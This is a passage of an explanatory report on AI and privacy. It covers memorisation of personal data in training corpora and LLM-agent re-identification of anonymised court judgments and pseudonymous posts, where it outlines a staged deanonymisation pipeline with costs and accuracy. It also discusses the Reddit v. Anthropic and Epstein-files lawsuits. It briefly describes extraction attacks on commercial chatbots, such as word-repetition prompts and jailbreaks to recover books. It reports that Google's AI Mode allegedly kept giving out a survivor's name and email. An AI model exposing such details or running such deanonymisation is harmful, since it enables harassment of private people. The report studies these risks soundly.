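Two invented cases show how these effects combine. Nora Feld's landlord sues her for $2,140 in unpaid rent, and the claim appears once in a county docket. Police arrest Victor Hale, a city councillor, for drunk driving, and 500 news sites carry the story. Suppose the docket entry and the news stories are all included in a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

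| Text | Copies | Tokens in the corpus | Average tokens per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble biography, smaller corpus | 16 | 100 billion | 6.25 billion |
| Hubble biography, larger corpus | 16 | 500 billion | 31 billion |
| Hale's arrest | 500 | 15 trillion | 30 billion |
| Feld's docket entry | 1 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |

Hale's story is about as common in its training corpus as a biography with 16 copies is in the larger Hubble corpus. The Hubble model trained on that corpus memorised such biographies less well than the one trained on the smaller corpus, but a larger model could retain more from the same exposure. This comparison can't give a precise probability that a model would retain Hale's story, because nobody has shown that the Hubble results scale smoothly to a corpus thirty times larger.

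Hale's position is worse because news spreads in different versions. Some editors shorten the story of his arrest, others rewrite it, and columnists mention it again at the next election. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, which might reduce 500 identical stories to one, but the altered versions can remain. The paraphrase experiment suggests that they help a model connect the arrest with Hale's name. A chatbot could probably describe his arrest without searching the web.

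Feld's entry is thirty times more diluted than a biography that appeared once in the larger Hubble corpus, so a model is very unlikely to recall it from her name. If a user asks whether she has ever been sued, the model might say it doesn't know, guess, or search the web and find the docket. The chance of recall rises if tenant-screening sites copy the entry, or if the docket repeats the claim beside her name twenty times.

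### How far the results apply to current models

Results from small open models are better evidence of how memorisation works than of how often a current chatbot will leak a detail. Today's leading models are probably far larger, which favours memorisation, but developers also train them on much more text. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot count how often a passage appears in it or find the exact words that came before a phone number. Training a model to refuse requests can also hide memorised information without erasing it. In Staufer's tests, models trained to follow instructions recalled most kinds of facts more consistently than versions without that training.

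Commercial chatbots retain some of their training text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print passages from its training data, including contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to recover whole books from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued a book's opening without a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals), while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed one. Extraction did not always succeed. Famous books appear online many times, so the experiment is better evidence about Hale's news story than about Feld's docket entry.

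Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, studied ordinary people as well as famous ones. They adapted Staufer's method to eight models, five of which they could reach only through companies' APIs. The strength of a model's associations reliably separated famous people from invented ones in all eight. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with 303 residents of the European Union. The model gave 11 of 50 personal features, including gender, hair colour, languages and sexual orientation, with at least 60% accuracy.

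A model could give many of these answers without remembering the person. A name often suggests someone's gender and country, and the country suggests languages and hair colour. Guessing that everyone is heterosexual would be right most of the time. Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o also got traits right that are less common worldwide, such as blue eyes. But blue eyes are common in parts of Europe, so a guess based on a name could still succeed. The study is better evidence that a commercial model makes confident and often correct statements about ordinary people than that it has memorised facts about them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

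### Who is exposed

People whose stories appear many times in the training data are most at risk from what a model retains. They include politicians and celebrities, but also crime victims, witnesses and defendants who never sought attention. If 500 sites report an arrest and 20 report the acquittal, the model is more likely to retain the arrest. It could then reproduce a true report of the arrest but omit the acquittal, which matters most to the person.

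Models may retain basic facts about people who are only moderately well known. Staufer tested models on the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. All the models recalled more about the better-known group, but Llama 3.1 8B still scored 22.4% on the lesser-known group. These lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, so they were better documented than most tenants or divorcing parents named in court filings.

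What a model retains about Dale Whitcomb depends on how many sites copied his booking photo and the charge beside it. If only one mugshot page carried them, a user could probably recover little from the model. Dozens of copied and reworded pages could lead the model to associate his name with shoplifting.

Fine-tuning on a small, specialised collection poses a different risk to the people named in it. A company that fine-tunes a legal assistant on a few thousand case files may train the model on each file several times, at the end of its training, when the model is most likely to retain data. Information about someone who has never appeared in the news could be easier to extract from that assistant than from a general chatbot.

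Carol Denby's divorce file exists online as a single scan, so a general model is unlikely to have learned her husband's accusation from it. The answer the rental agent saw more likely came from retrieval.

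## Identifying people in anonymised Swiss judgments and pseudonymous forum posts

The rental agent found Carol Denby's divorce by typing her name into a chatbot. That would not work if the court had removed her name from the file before publishing it, or if she had written about the divorce on a forum under a pseudonym. But someone may still be able to work out who she is from the remaining text, which researchers call re-identification. In 2023 a Swiss team tested language models on re-identifying people in court judgments, and they almost always failed. In February 2026 another team gave online profiles to AI agents that could search the web. In the largest test, the agents correctly named two thirds of the people.

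### Why Switzerland publishes judgments without names

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court publishes its judgments so that the public can see how judges decide, but it masks the identities of the people in them. According to the court, its staff have had software to help with this since 2013. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), who worked with the court on *Anonymity at Risk?*, explain that the software suggests passages and a person decides whether to mask them. In an earlier project, the team raised the share of such passages that the software catches from 83% to 93%.

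Re-identification already harms people in Switzerland. Over about a decade, at least 18 name-change requests followed the re-identification of a convicted person. Nyffenegger and colleagues attribute these re-identifications to careless media coverage, and mention extortion and unfair treatment by insurers as other possible harms.

Dutch courts also replace the names of individuals with words such as "plaintiff" before putting judgments online. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) points out that nobody can then search the records for a particular person. A landlord can't use them to check on a tenant, but a lawyer can still learn almost as much from them about how courts treat unpaid rent.

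Masking also makes courts more willing to publish. German courts published barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, and Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect this was partly because they feared liability for poor anonymisation. Exaggerating the risk of re-identification could therefore reduce public access to the law.

### Asking models to name the parties

Nyffenegger and colleagues began with the Federal Supreme Court's judgments from 2019. They chose this court partly because newspapers cover its cases more than those of other courts, which should make its parties easier to identify. The court also knew who the parties were and agreed to check a limited number of guesses, which the researchers could not otherwise have verified.

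Researchers asked several models to name the anonymised person in Swiss court judgments. Most of these models had been trained on Swiss news or court text. The others were GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and mT0, an open multilingual model. None could search the web. Out of 7,673 judgments, the models identified one person. Most of the other answers repeated a word from the judgment or were not names.

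GPT-4's failure to identify anyone may not mean that it was unable to. The researchers gave it only 50 judgments, the ones for which other models had made the most believable guesses, and it consistently answered that the person was not in the text. They thought this might reflect OpenAI's privacy training. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models with web search and told some of them to respect privacy. In 37% of the responses that withheld the person's name, the model had already found it during its search.

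To check whether models could do the task at all, Nyffenegger and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, masked the subjects' names and reworded the text. Each model got five guesses per person. The partial name match score (PNMS) is the share of biographies for which at least one guess contained any part of the right name, so "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell. The last name match score (LNMS) considers only surnames. The team combined them into a weighted score, W-PNMS:

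W-PNMS = 0.35 × PNMS + 0.65 × LNMS

GPT-4 had a PNMS of 0.71 and a weighted score of 0.65, which implies that it got the surname right for about 62% of the biographies. GPT-3.5 had a weighted score of 0.46, and mT0 had 0.31. Another measure was the number of letters separating the best guess from the true name, divided by the name's length. "Alice Cooper" is two letters away from "Alina Cooper", which gives 2/12, or about 0.17. GPT-4's average was also 0.17, so its best guesses were usually close to the full name.

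These biographies describe people who have been written about extensively, and the models had probably trained on many of the original articles, so the test mostly measures what a model has memorised. Rewording the biographies lowered the best open models' average score only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27 when the models were given 1,000 characters. Models did better if they were larger, trained to follow instructions, or given a longer extract.

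### When newspapers fill in the name

Suppose a judgment concerns "A.", a dentist who received a four-year sentence for billing insurers for 212 crowns she never fitted. One newspaper article gives the number of crowns and the town where she worked. Another gives the sentence and the name of her practice. A third, written when the practice opened, names its owner. A reader can identify her as "A." by combining the three articles, but not from any one of them alone.

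This invented case resembles seven real ones in which Nyffenegger and colleagues identified the person by hand, using clues such as the file number or the sentence. They gathered about 100 articles on each case, partly by searching for the person's name once they knew it, and mixed in 1,000 unrelated articles. Models relying only on their training named none of the seven people. The team then built a system that retrieved the most relevant passages from the articles and gave them to the model with a summary of the judgment. With this system, GPT-3.5 identified four people and GPT-4 five, though each gave only one full name. Both missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

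Seven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the researchers had already done the hardest part by finding the articles. But a 2023 model could often match a masked judgment to the right news stories once it had them. An agent that searches the web can now look for the articles itself.

Researchers had linked Swiss judgments to outside sources before they tried language models. Nyffenegger and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which Vokinger and Mühlematter matched drug and medical terms in judgments to public sources. Niklaus later used simple pattern-matching to extract project numbers from judgments on government contracts and looked them up in a public database of tenders. In both cases, the researchers identified companies. A project number can be looked up directly in a register, but few private disputes contain anything like it.

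German experiments with human attackers gave similar results. In *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, Evert (2025) reports that six people tried to identify anyone they could in ten district-court judgments chosen for their many revealing details, with 35 minutes for each. They recognised an insurance company from the format of its case reference and a city from its rent index, but identified no private individual. They also made false matches, including one to a press report of a similar accident whose date differed by exactly a month. Evert's team also examined 17 better-known cases from regional courts. Attackers succeeded in a few, mostly because the press had covered those cases.

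The way a court masks a name also affects how easily the person can be identified. In an experiment that Evert summarises, 54 law students tried to identify people in 50 published German judgments. Initials appeared in successful attempts almost four times as often as omissions that left no trace of the name, although the judgments contained roughly equal numbers of each. German courts have nevertheless dismissed lawsuits over poor anonymisation because they considered initials sufficient.

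No one appears to have published a repeat of the Swiss test with current models or search agents. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (August 2025) still relied on the Swiss study for its conclusion that the risk was low for well-anonymised Swiss judgments. That conclusion is based on models from 2023 that could not look anything up. It may still hold for a dispute that no newspaper covered, such as one over a garden fence, but it offers little reassurance to the dentist.

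### What posts give away

People who post under a pseudonym anonymise themselves, usually post by post. Suppose a Reddit user writes that he sat his Leaving Cert, the Irish school-leaving exam, in the summer of the World Cup in Italy. That was 1990, so he is now about 54. In another thread he complains that the Luas, Dublin's tram, made him late for a night shift on the ward. He has never posted his age, city or job, but a careful reader can infer all three and estimate his income from public pay scales.

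Language models can infer personal details from forum posts cheaply and for thousands of people. Nyffenegger and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Staab and colleagues inferred details such as age, gender and location from Reddit comments, without trying to find names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same line of work found models could also infer occupation and income with high accuracy. A later system, AutoProfiler, got 85% to 92% of the details right, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether the details led to a real person.

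A few ordinary facts can identify someone because each one rules out most of the remaining candidates. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Informal text can also identify people, as journalists showed in the 2000s after AOL, an internet company, released users' search queries under numbers instead of names. The queries of user 4417749 suggested an elderly woman with a dog in a particular town, and reporters used them to find her at home.

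### From a profile to a candidate name

Lermen and colleagues set out to automate the whole process, which they divide into stages. A model first reads a person's posts and extracts the revealing details. A search then produces a list of possible people. A model compares these candidates with the profile, looking for contradictions as well as matches, and estimates its confidence so that the system can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. In the experiments on the open web, an agent searched for and compared candidates itself. The team published neither its prompts nor its code.

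It is hard to check the answers in such a study without exposing people who want to stay hidden, so the team used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, handles, web addresses and other direct identifiers from their profiles, and the agent then tried to identify them. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its recall (the share of people it identified) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%.

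Each profile cost $1 to $4 to investigate, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. That work used to take an investigator hours, so it was worthwhile only for important targets, but a jealous former partner or a nosy employer can afford a few dollars a profile.

The team also searched in the other direction, from a known person to a hidden account, by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With precision held at 99%, the full system correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. Without the stage where a model compares candidates, it matched 4.4%, and an adaptation of an older statistical method matched 0.1%.

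People who post more are easier to identify. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two artificial accounts, one for the largest film forum and one for smaller forums, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had only one film in common and 48.1% of those whose accounts had ten or more in common.

### Are the test profiles too easy?

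The 67% is not an estimate for the average Reddit user. Lermen and colleagues concede that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The people in the test had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn, so they had not tried to hide who they were. The editing also left in institutions, interests and the names of people connected to the user, which a cautious poster might never mention.

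They argue that the errors should carry over better than the successes, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about real accounts. But precision also depends on how many accounts have a true match among the candidates. If that share is π, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is the share of matchable accounts that the system links to the right person, and FMR is the share it links to the wrong one. Among accounts with no true match, FPIR is the share for which the system names somebody anyway. If every account has a match, a system with a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 5% and an FPIR of 1% has a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of its identifications are correct. If only one account in a hundred has a match, precision drops to 32%.

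Lermen and colleagues examined this problem by adding 5,000 Reddit profiles with no match. They report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. By the formula, the system could wrongly name someone for at most about one unmatched account in a million, and a test on 5,000 accounts cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The finding suggests that some people are very easy to identify, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system would work across the whole internet.

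Tests on real anonymised text are more direct. Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work after removing identifying details. Of the 125 scientists in the collection, Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 who had discussed their past research. They judged that it identified nine, got two wrong and declined to answer or gave up on the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

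Wen and Li also had a model write invented interviews with 822 real people, so that they knew who each subject was. These people had answered questions on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and usually link to pages about their work. The model used facts from those pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people, about fourteen times the verified rate for the real interviews. Some of the gap may come from correct matches in the real interviews that nobody could verify, but the gap supports the objection that test sets made from public people overstate the danger to everyone else.

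Even when the average risk of identification is low, some people face a much higher risk. A scientist who describes an unusual project has often published a paper about it, and a forum account can contain years of posts, far more material than one interview. Attackers can also concentrate on the easy cases, because models' confidence ratings help show which answers are likely to be correct. When Wen and Li counted only the names that the six strongest search systems marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

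### Why the results differ

| Test | Text about each person | Other information available | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyffenegger and colleagues, all judgments | One masked judgment | Only what the model had learned in training | 1 in 7,673 judgments |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues, selected cases | One masked judgment | About 1,700 news articles | 5 of 7, mostly by partial name |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | An edited profile based on many posts | The web | 226 of 338 |
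| Lermen and colleagues, scientists | One real interview | The web | 9 of 33, by the researchers' judgment |
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | One interview based on public facts | The web, except r/IAmA | Up to 48% of 822 |

Web access explains part of the difference, since the Swiss team's models had none. Wen and Li ran four models with and without search, and search helped all four. But three recent open models still named 15% to 28% of the people without search, so newer models also contain more knowledge than the ones the Swiss team used.

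How easily a person can be identified probably depends most on how much other text exists about them. In slides on the Swiss study, Nyffenegger lists three conditions for a match: the press must have covered the case in enough detail, the judgment must contain something distinctive, such as the sentence or a technical term, and the model must be able to connect the two. Wen and Li's agents gave the correct name in over 88% of cases once the person had appeared in their search results. A Hacker News user with a LinkedIn page already has a profile to compare with their posts, but for a tenant in a Swiss rent dispute there is usually nothing online to compare with the judgment.

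That can change when litigants write about their own cases. If the tenant describes the same leaking ceiling and 14-month rent reduction on a forum, an agent could link the judgment to the forum account, and the account's other posts could lead to a name, even if neither text identifies the tenant on its own. No study in this group tested judgments and forum posts together, but the matching would resemble how Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit accounts.

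Masking more words gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of interviews where models had already identified the person. At least one model could still do so in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Forum users can change such details freely, but a court cannot invent the length of a sentence or the nature of an injury if readers are to understand the ruling.

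Courts could at least run these attacks on their own judgments before publishing them. Nyffenegger and colleagues recommend doing so regularly, and *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) makes the same case for other documents. Unlike outside researchers, courts would know whether an attack had identified the right person. A judgment that passes can still fail later, when a newspaper writes about the case or a better model is released, so courts would also need to retest old judgments and replace the published copies of any that fail.

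### What people expect when they post

Someone who asks about a divorce on a forum under a made-up name expects strangers to read the post, but probably does not expect their employer to learn who wrote it. In terms of contextual integrity, the user shares the facts on the condition that they are not linked to the user's name. Lermen and colleagues say that the average user has long assumed that identifying the person behind an account takes too much effort for anyone to bother. They do not support this with a survey, but the habit of creating a "throwaway" account for one embarrassing question suggests that many people make a similar assumption.

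The researchers' success rate depended sharply on how much a user had shared, so their conclusion that pseudonymity no longer gives meaningful protection online is too strong for a throwaway account with one vague post. It is fairer for an account in which someone has discussed their job, town and hobbies for ten years. Such a user may have revealed enough to be identified even if they were careful in every post.

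Reddit users also expect to be able to delete what they post. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* reports that Reddit lets people delete posts for any reason and automatically passes the deletions on to companies that license its data. The licence requires those companies to use the Compliance API, which tells them when a user deletes something, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*.

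Suppose Carol Denby had posted on Reddit in 2023 about her husband's accusation and deleted the post a year later. Neither visitors nor agents searching the live site could then find it. A company that licensed Reddit's data would get a notice and could remove the post before training its next model, but a company that had scraped the site would get no notice. Deletion would not alter a model already trained on the post. An old web crawl that still contains the post is probably the greater danger, because an agent with access to the crawl could read her exact words.

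Starting a new account may not stop someone who has kept the old posts from linking the two. Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later account, with a one-year gap between them, and placed the later accounts among 10,000 candidates. They matched a third of the users' accounts at 99% precision. The halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone has tried to keep separate, so a determined user could be harder to match.

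### Reddit's claim about deleted posts

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's bots had copied posts as training data without a licence. Reddit says the bots visited the site more than 100,000 times in the months after Anthropic said they had stopped. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit also argues that without a licence or a connection to the Compliance API, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts remain in Claude. This argument does not depend on Claude having repeated any particular deleted post.

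Anthropic has responded mainly with copyright law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic's lawyers called the claim that the company copied posts for training a "quintessential" copyright claim. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so on this view it has presented a copyright case as a contract case. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. In 2023, before the suit, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training Claude was a "quintessentially lawful use of materials", according to Fortune (2025).

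Anthropic had moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court, and in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. A state claim survives if it contains an "extra element" that copyright does not cover. Reddit had alleged that its contract with its users included duties to protect their privacy, and that Anthropic had bypassed technical measures meant to safeguard it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the judge found the extra element in these allegations for the claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's contracts with its users.

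She wrote in her order that Anthropic was bound by Reddit's user agreement, but she was deciding only which court should hear the case. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, the statement rests on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

Back in state court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, an argument that a claim fails in law even if the alleged facts are true. The two sides argued over it before Judge Harold Kahn for nearly two hours on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026). No decision appears to have been reported since.

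Reddit's interests only partly match those of the people who deleted their posts. It sells access to their writing and wants damages for the licence fees it did not receive from Anthropic. It has also asked the court to make Anthropic delete every model and dataset that contains Reddit content, which would go much further than any one user's request. A narrower win could push AI companies towards licences with deletion notices, which would help users whose posts have not yet gone into a model. But the contract would still be between two companies, and a user would have to rely on one of them to find out whether a deleted post had been used to train Claude.

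## The Epstein files: AI search and victims' names released by mistake

The US Department of Justice published files about Jeffrey Epstein in late 2025 and early 2026. According to a lawsuit that Jane Doe 1, a survivor of sexual abuse by Epstein, filed in California in March 2026, the department exposed the names and contact details of about 100 survivors. It later withdrew thousands of documents, but Doe alleges that Google's AI search tool kept giving out her details. No court has yet decided whether her allegations are true.

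### How the redactions failed

Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in federal custody in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to release its unclassified files on him. Some survivors had campaigned for the release. The Act exempted victims' personal details and medical files whose disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*. Disputes over public records are usually about what should stay private, but Congress had settled that before the department published anything.

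The department posted about 3.5 million pages between 19 December and 30 January. *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), by Doe's lawyers at Erickson Kramer Osborne, describes what went wrong. In some PDFs, staff had put black boxes over names without deleting the text underneath, so anyone could copy the passage into a text editor and read it. Search engines can index such hidden text, so a search for a survivor's name could bring up a page where the name isn't visible. Free Law Project's X-Ray tool checks court filings for the same mistake. Other files had sensitive text in their metadata, the information a file carries about itself, which can include edit history and internal comments, as FindLaw explains. Some details blacked out in one document were visible in another. The department also accepted other agencies' redactions without checking them, and did not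 review foreign-language files or files its software could not handle.

The Justice Department blamed the mistaken releases on human and technical errors and the limits of its document-review platform. In February the survivors' lawyers complained to the department about thousands of redaction errors, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). They also wrote to the two New York judges who had presided over the criminal cases against Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. One judge, Paul Engelmayer, noted that his court had authority over only a small part of the released material. The other, Richard Berman, held hearings and told the government to fix the problem. On 5 February officials told him they had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents.

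Withdrawing the documents did not remove the copies that search engines and other websites had already made. Doe's lawyers say that the government knew about these copies and never asked anyone to take them down. The plaintiffs also allege that some victims' names, email addresses and photographs were still fully viewable in July. Strangers have called, emailed and threatened survivors, and accused them of conspiring with Epstein.

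### What AI Mode allegedly answered

Google's AI Mode breaks a question into smaller ones, runs many searches at once and writes a single prose reply from the results. Doe's lawyers quote its response when asked whether her name appeared in the released files. AI Mode allegedly replied that it did, citing unredacted documents and searchable databases, and described her as the sender of several emails. The reply also included her full name and her email address, with a link that opened a message to her. The lawyers write that AI Mode produced this answer repeatedly, on different devices.

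Doe and her lawyers asked Google several times in February and March to remove the material, and gave it specific URLs. They allege that AI Mode was still producing such answers weeks after the first request. Google did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* (2026).

Whoever asked this question already knew Doe's name, but the answer confirmed that she was in the files and gave them a way to contact her. The quoted answer does not call her a victim, so a reader could mistake her for one of Epstein's associates, as strangers have accused survivors of being. But if AI Mode had called her a victim, it would have revealed what she most wanted to keep private, so any answer confirming that she was in the files would have put her at risk.

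Doe's lawyers argue that AI Mode is "not a neutral search index" because it packages victims' details into a narrative. With a list of links, the user would have had to open the documents and look for her address, and the effort of searching millions of pages gives some protection. Google could reply that an ordinary search for Doe's name might have led to the same page in two clicks. The lawsuit also objects to ordinary search results and stored copies of pages, but the argument about AI Mode's written answers does not help her with those claims.

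The lawyers add that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no victim-related information in "similar repeated testing". They do not state the dates, the wording of the questions, the number of attempts or whether web search was on. Without search, a chatbot probably could not have drawn on documents released a few weeks earlier. A chatbot with search might have used an index that lacked the documents, or it might have found Doe's name and withheld it, as some models did in Wen and Li's experiments. If the tests were fair, they suggest that an AI company can offer a useful product without giving out this information. They are not evidence that the three companies had built a safeguard for victims, or that their chatbots would still have given no such information if someone had phrased the question differently.

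Doe's lawyers did not report testing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 June they filed an amended complaint that added xAI as a defendant and four more survivors, Jane Does 2 to 5, as plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that both companies' search and AI tools kept displaying survivors' details after the department had removed or redacted its own copies, and after survivors had asked the companies to stop. They accuse both companies of unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, negligence and negligently causing emotional distress.

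### Where the case stands

Google and xAI filed a joint motion on 7 August to dismiss the claims against them, and the government filed its own motion to dismiss. The Justice Department denies that it disclosed the names willfully, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.

On 28 September the magistrate judge, Virginia DeMarchi, paused discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over evidence) for the two companies, reasoning that she could decide their motion from the complaint alone. She refused the government the same pause because the dispute over its conduct depends more on facts and the government holds some of the evidence.

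The judge never ruled on the companies' arguments. On 13 November the plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint, and the same day she denied the companies' motion as moot because the new complaint had replaced the one it challenged. Google and xAI can file another motion. The docket lists Jane Does 1, 2, 3 and 5 as filing the new complaint, but not Jane Doe 4. The judge appears to have made no further ruling by early December. Under a schedule she set in July, the plaintiffs have until June 2027 to ask her to let them sue on behalf of all the affected survivors.

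### Section 230 and generated answers

The companies' most obvious defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection does not apply if the service was even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The dispute over AI Mode is therefore about who provided the sentences about Doe.

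Google can reasonably argue that the government supplied the information, since her name, her email address and the messages all came from its documents. Courts have protected automated extracts before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found that Google's preview of a legal text joined the end of one case to the start of his own, placing his name beside the words "indecency with a child". His case did not involve that crime. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Section 230 protected Google, because another company had supplied the text and Google had only shortened it.

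Google's AI Mode allegedly wrote a sentence confirming that Doe's name was in the release, which no released document had stated, and added a link for contacting her. The appeals court in Richmond refused to apply Section 230 to some claims against Source for Public Data, the court-records site that wrote its own summaries of criminal charges. DeMarchi does not have to follow that decision, but she must follow *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the appeals court for California and other western states held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

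The result under that test is hard to predict. The alleged wrong is the exposure of private details, which the government had already exposed. But AI Mode allegedly picked those details out of millions of pages and put them next to a link that makes harassment easier. The link may be Doe's best evidence, because it is harder to attribute to the government than her name is.

Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, says the law does not protect chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *Epstein victims sue Google, claim AI Mode exposed personal information*. Courts interpret the text that Congress passed, so they may give his current view little weight.

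Two judges have recently let defamation suits over Google's AI answers go forward. In July, a Delaware judge allowed a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a suit by the author James Keene, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Both men complain of false statements, and it is difficult for Google to argue that someone else provided a false statement if no source contains it. The Epstein plaintiffs, however, complain of accurate information that was in the source. Section 230 could therefore give an AI company more protection for accurately repeating leaked private information than for falsely saying that someone committed a crime.

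DeMarchi's earlier decisions favour the companies on one part of the case. Parents and others sued TikTok and YouTube because using the sites' reporting tools did not get harmful videos removed. In February 2025 she held that Section 230 bars claims based on a duty to remove reported videos, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok win dismissal of US claims over content moderation* (2025). She dismissed the suit for good that December. TikTok's lawyers, King & Spalding (2025), said she had found that Section 230 and the First Amendment largely blocked the claims. X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court not to hear a similar case, calls this the "longstanding consensus interpretation" of the law.

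The complaint that Google ignored removal requests looks much like those cases, in which users had uploaded the videos. Doe has a better chance if she sues Google for writing the answer about her, because its own software produced that text.

On 10 August 2026 the same western appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately after a judge rejected its Section 230 defence. The opinion by Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, means that a company in that position has to wait to appeal. If DeMarchi rejects Google's defence, Google would now probably face discovery before it could appeal, and the plaintiffs could ask for records of what AI Mode retrieved and how Google handled Doe's requests.

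### Free speech and the duty of care

The First Amendment may be a harder obstacle for the survivors than Section 230. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department mistakenly left a report naming a rape victim in its press room, where signs warned that victims' names were not public. A trainee reporter copied the report, and the newspaper printed her name, against its own policy. A man then called the victim's mother and threatened to rape the victim again, and the victim moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000.

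The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, unless the punishment serves a state interest of the highest order. The Court reasoned that the government could have kept the name secret and should not make the press responsible for the government's mistake. Google could make nearly the same argument about documents it copied from a government website.

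Doe's case differs in ways that could matter, because the Court did not hold that truthful publication is always protected. The justices judged public significance by the newspaper's article as a whole, which reported a violent crime. AI Mode's alleged answer is about whether one private woman appears in the files, and it is hard to see why the public needs her email address. The newspaper also printed the name once, while AI Mode allegedly repeated Doe's details after the government had withdrawn documents and she had told Google about the harm.

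A free-speech defence could also weaken the Section 230 defence. If Google describes the answer as its own speech, it will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided it. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it denied Section 230 protection for TikTok's recommendations because it considered them TikTok's own expression. Courts in California don't have to follow that decision.

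Negligence claims require a duty of care. Doe's lawyers rely on California's general duty to act reasonably, on Google's control over the information, and on a stronger duty once Google had received notice. California does not usually require people to protect others from strangers, such as those threatening the survivors, unless they created or increased the danger. Google's duty may therefore depend on whether writing an answer with a contact link increased the danger in a way that leaving a page where people can find it would not.

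The lawyers also cite the California Consumer Privacy Act, which is a weaker basis. The act rules out using its provisions to support private lawsuits under other laws. Its exemption for government records may also apply, although the plaintiffs could argue that the department did not release their details lawfully.

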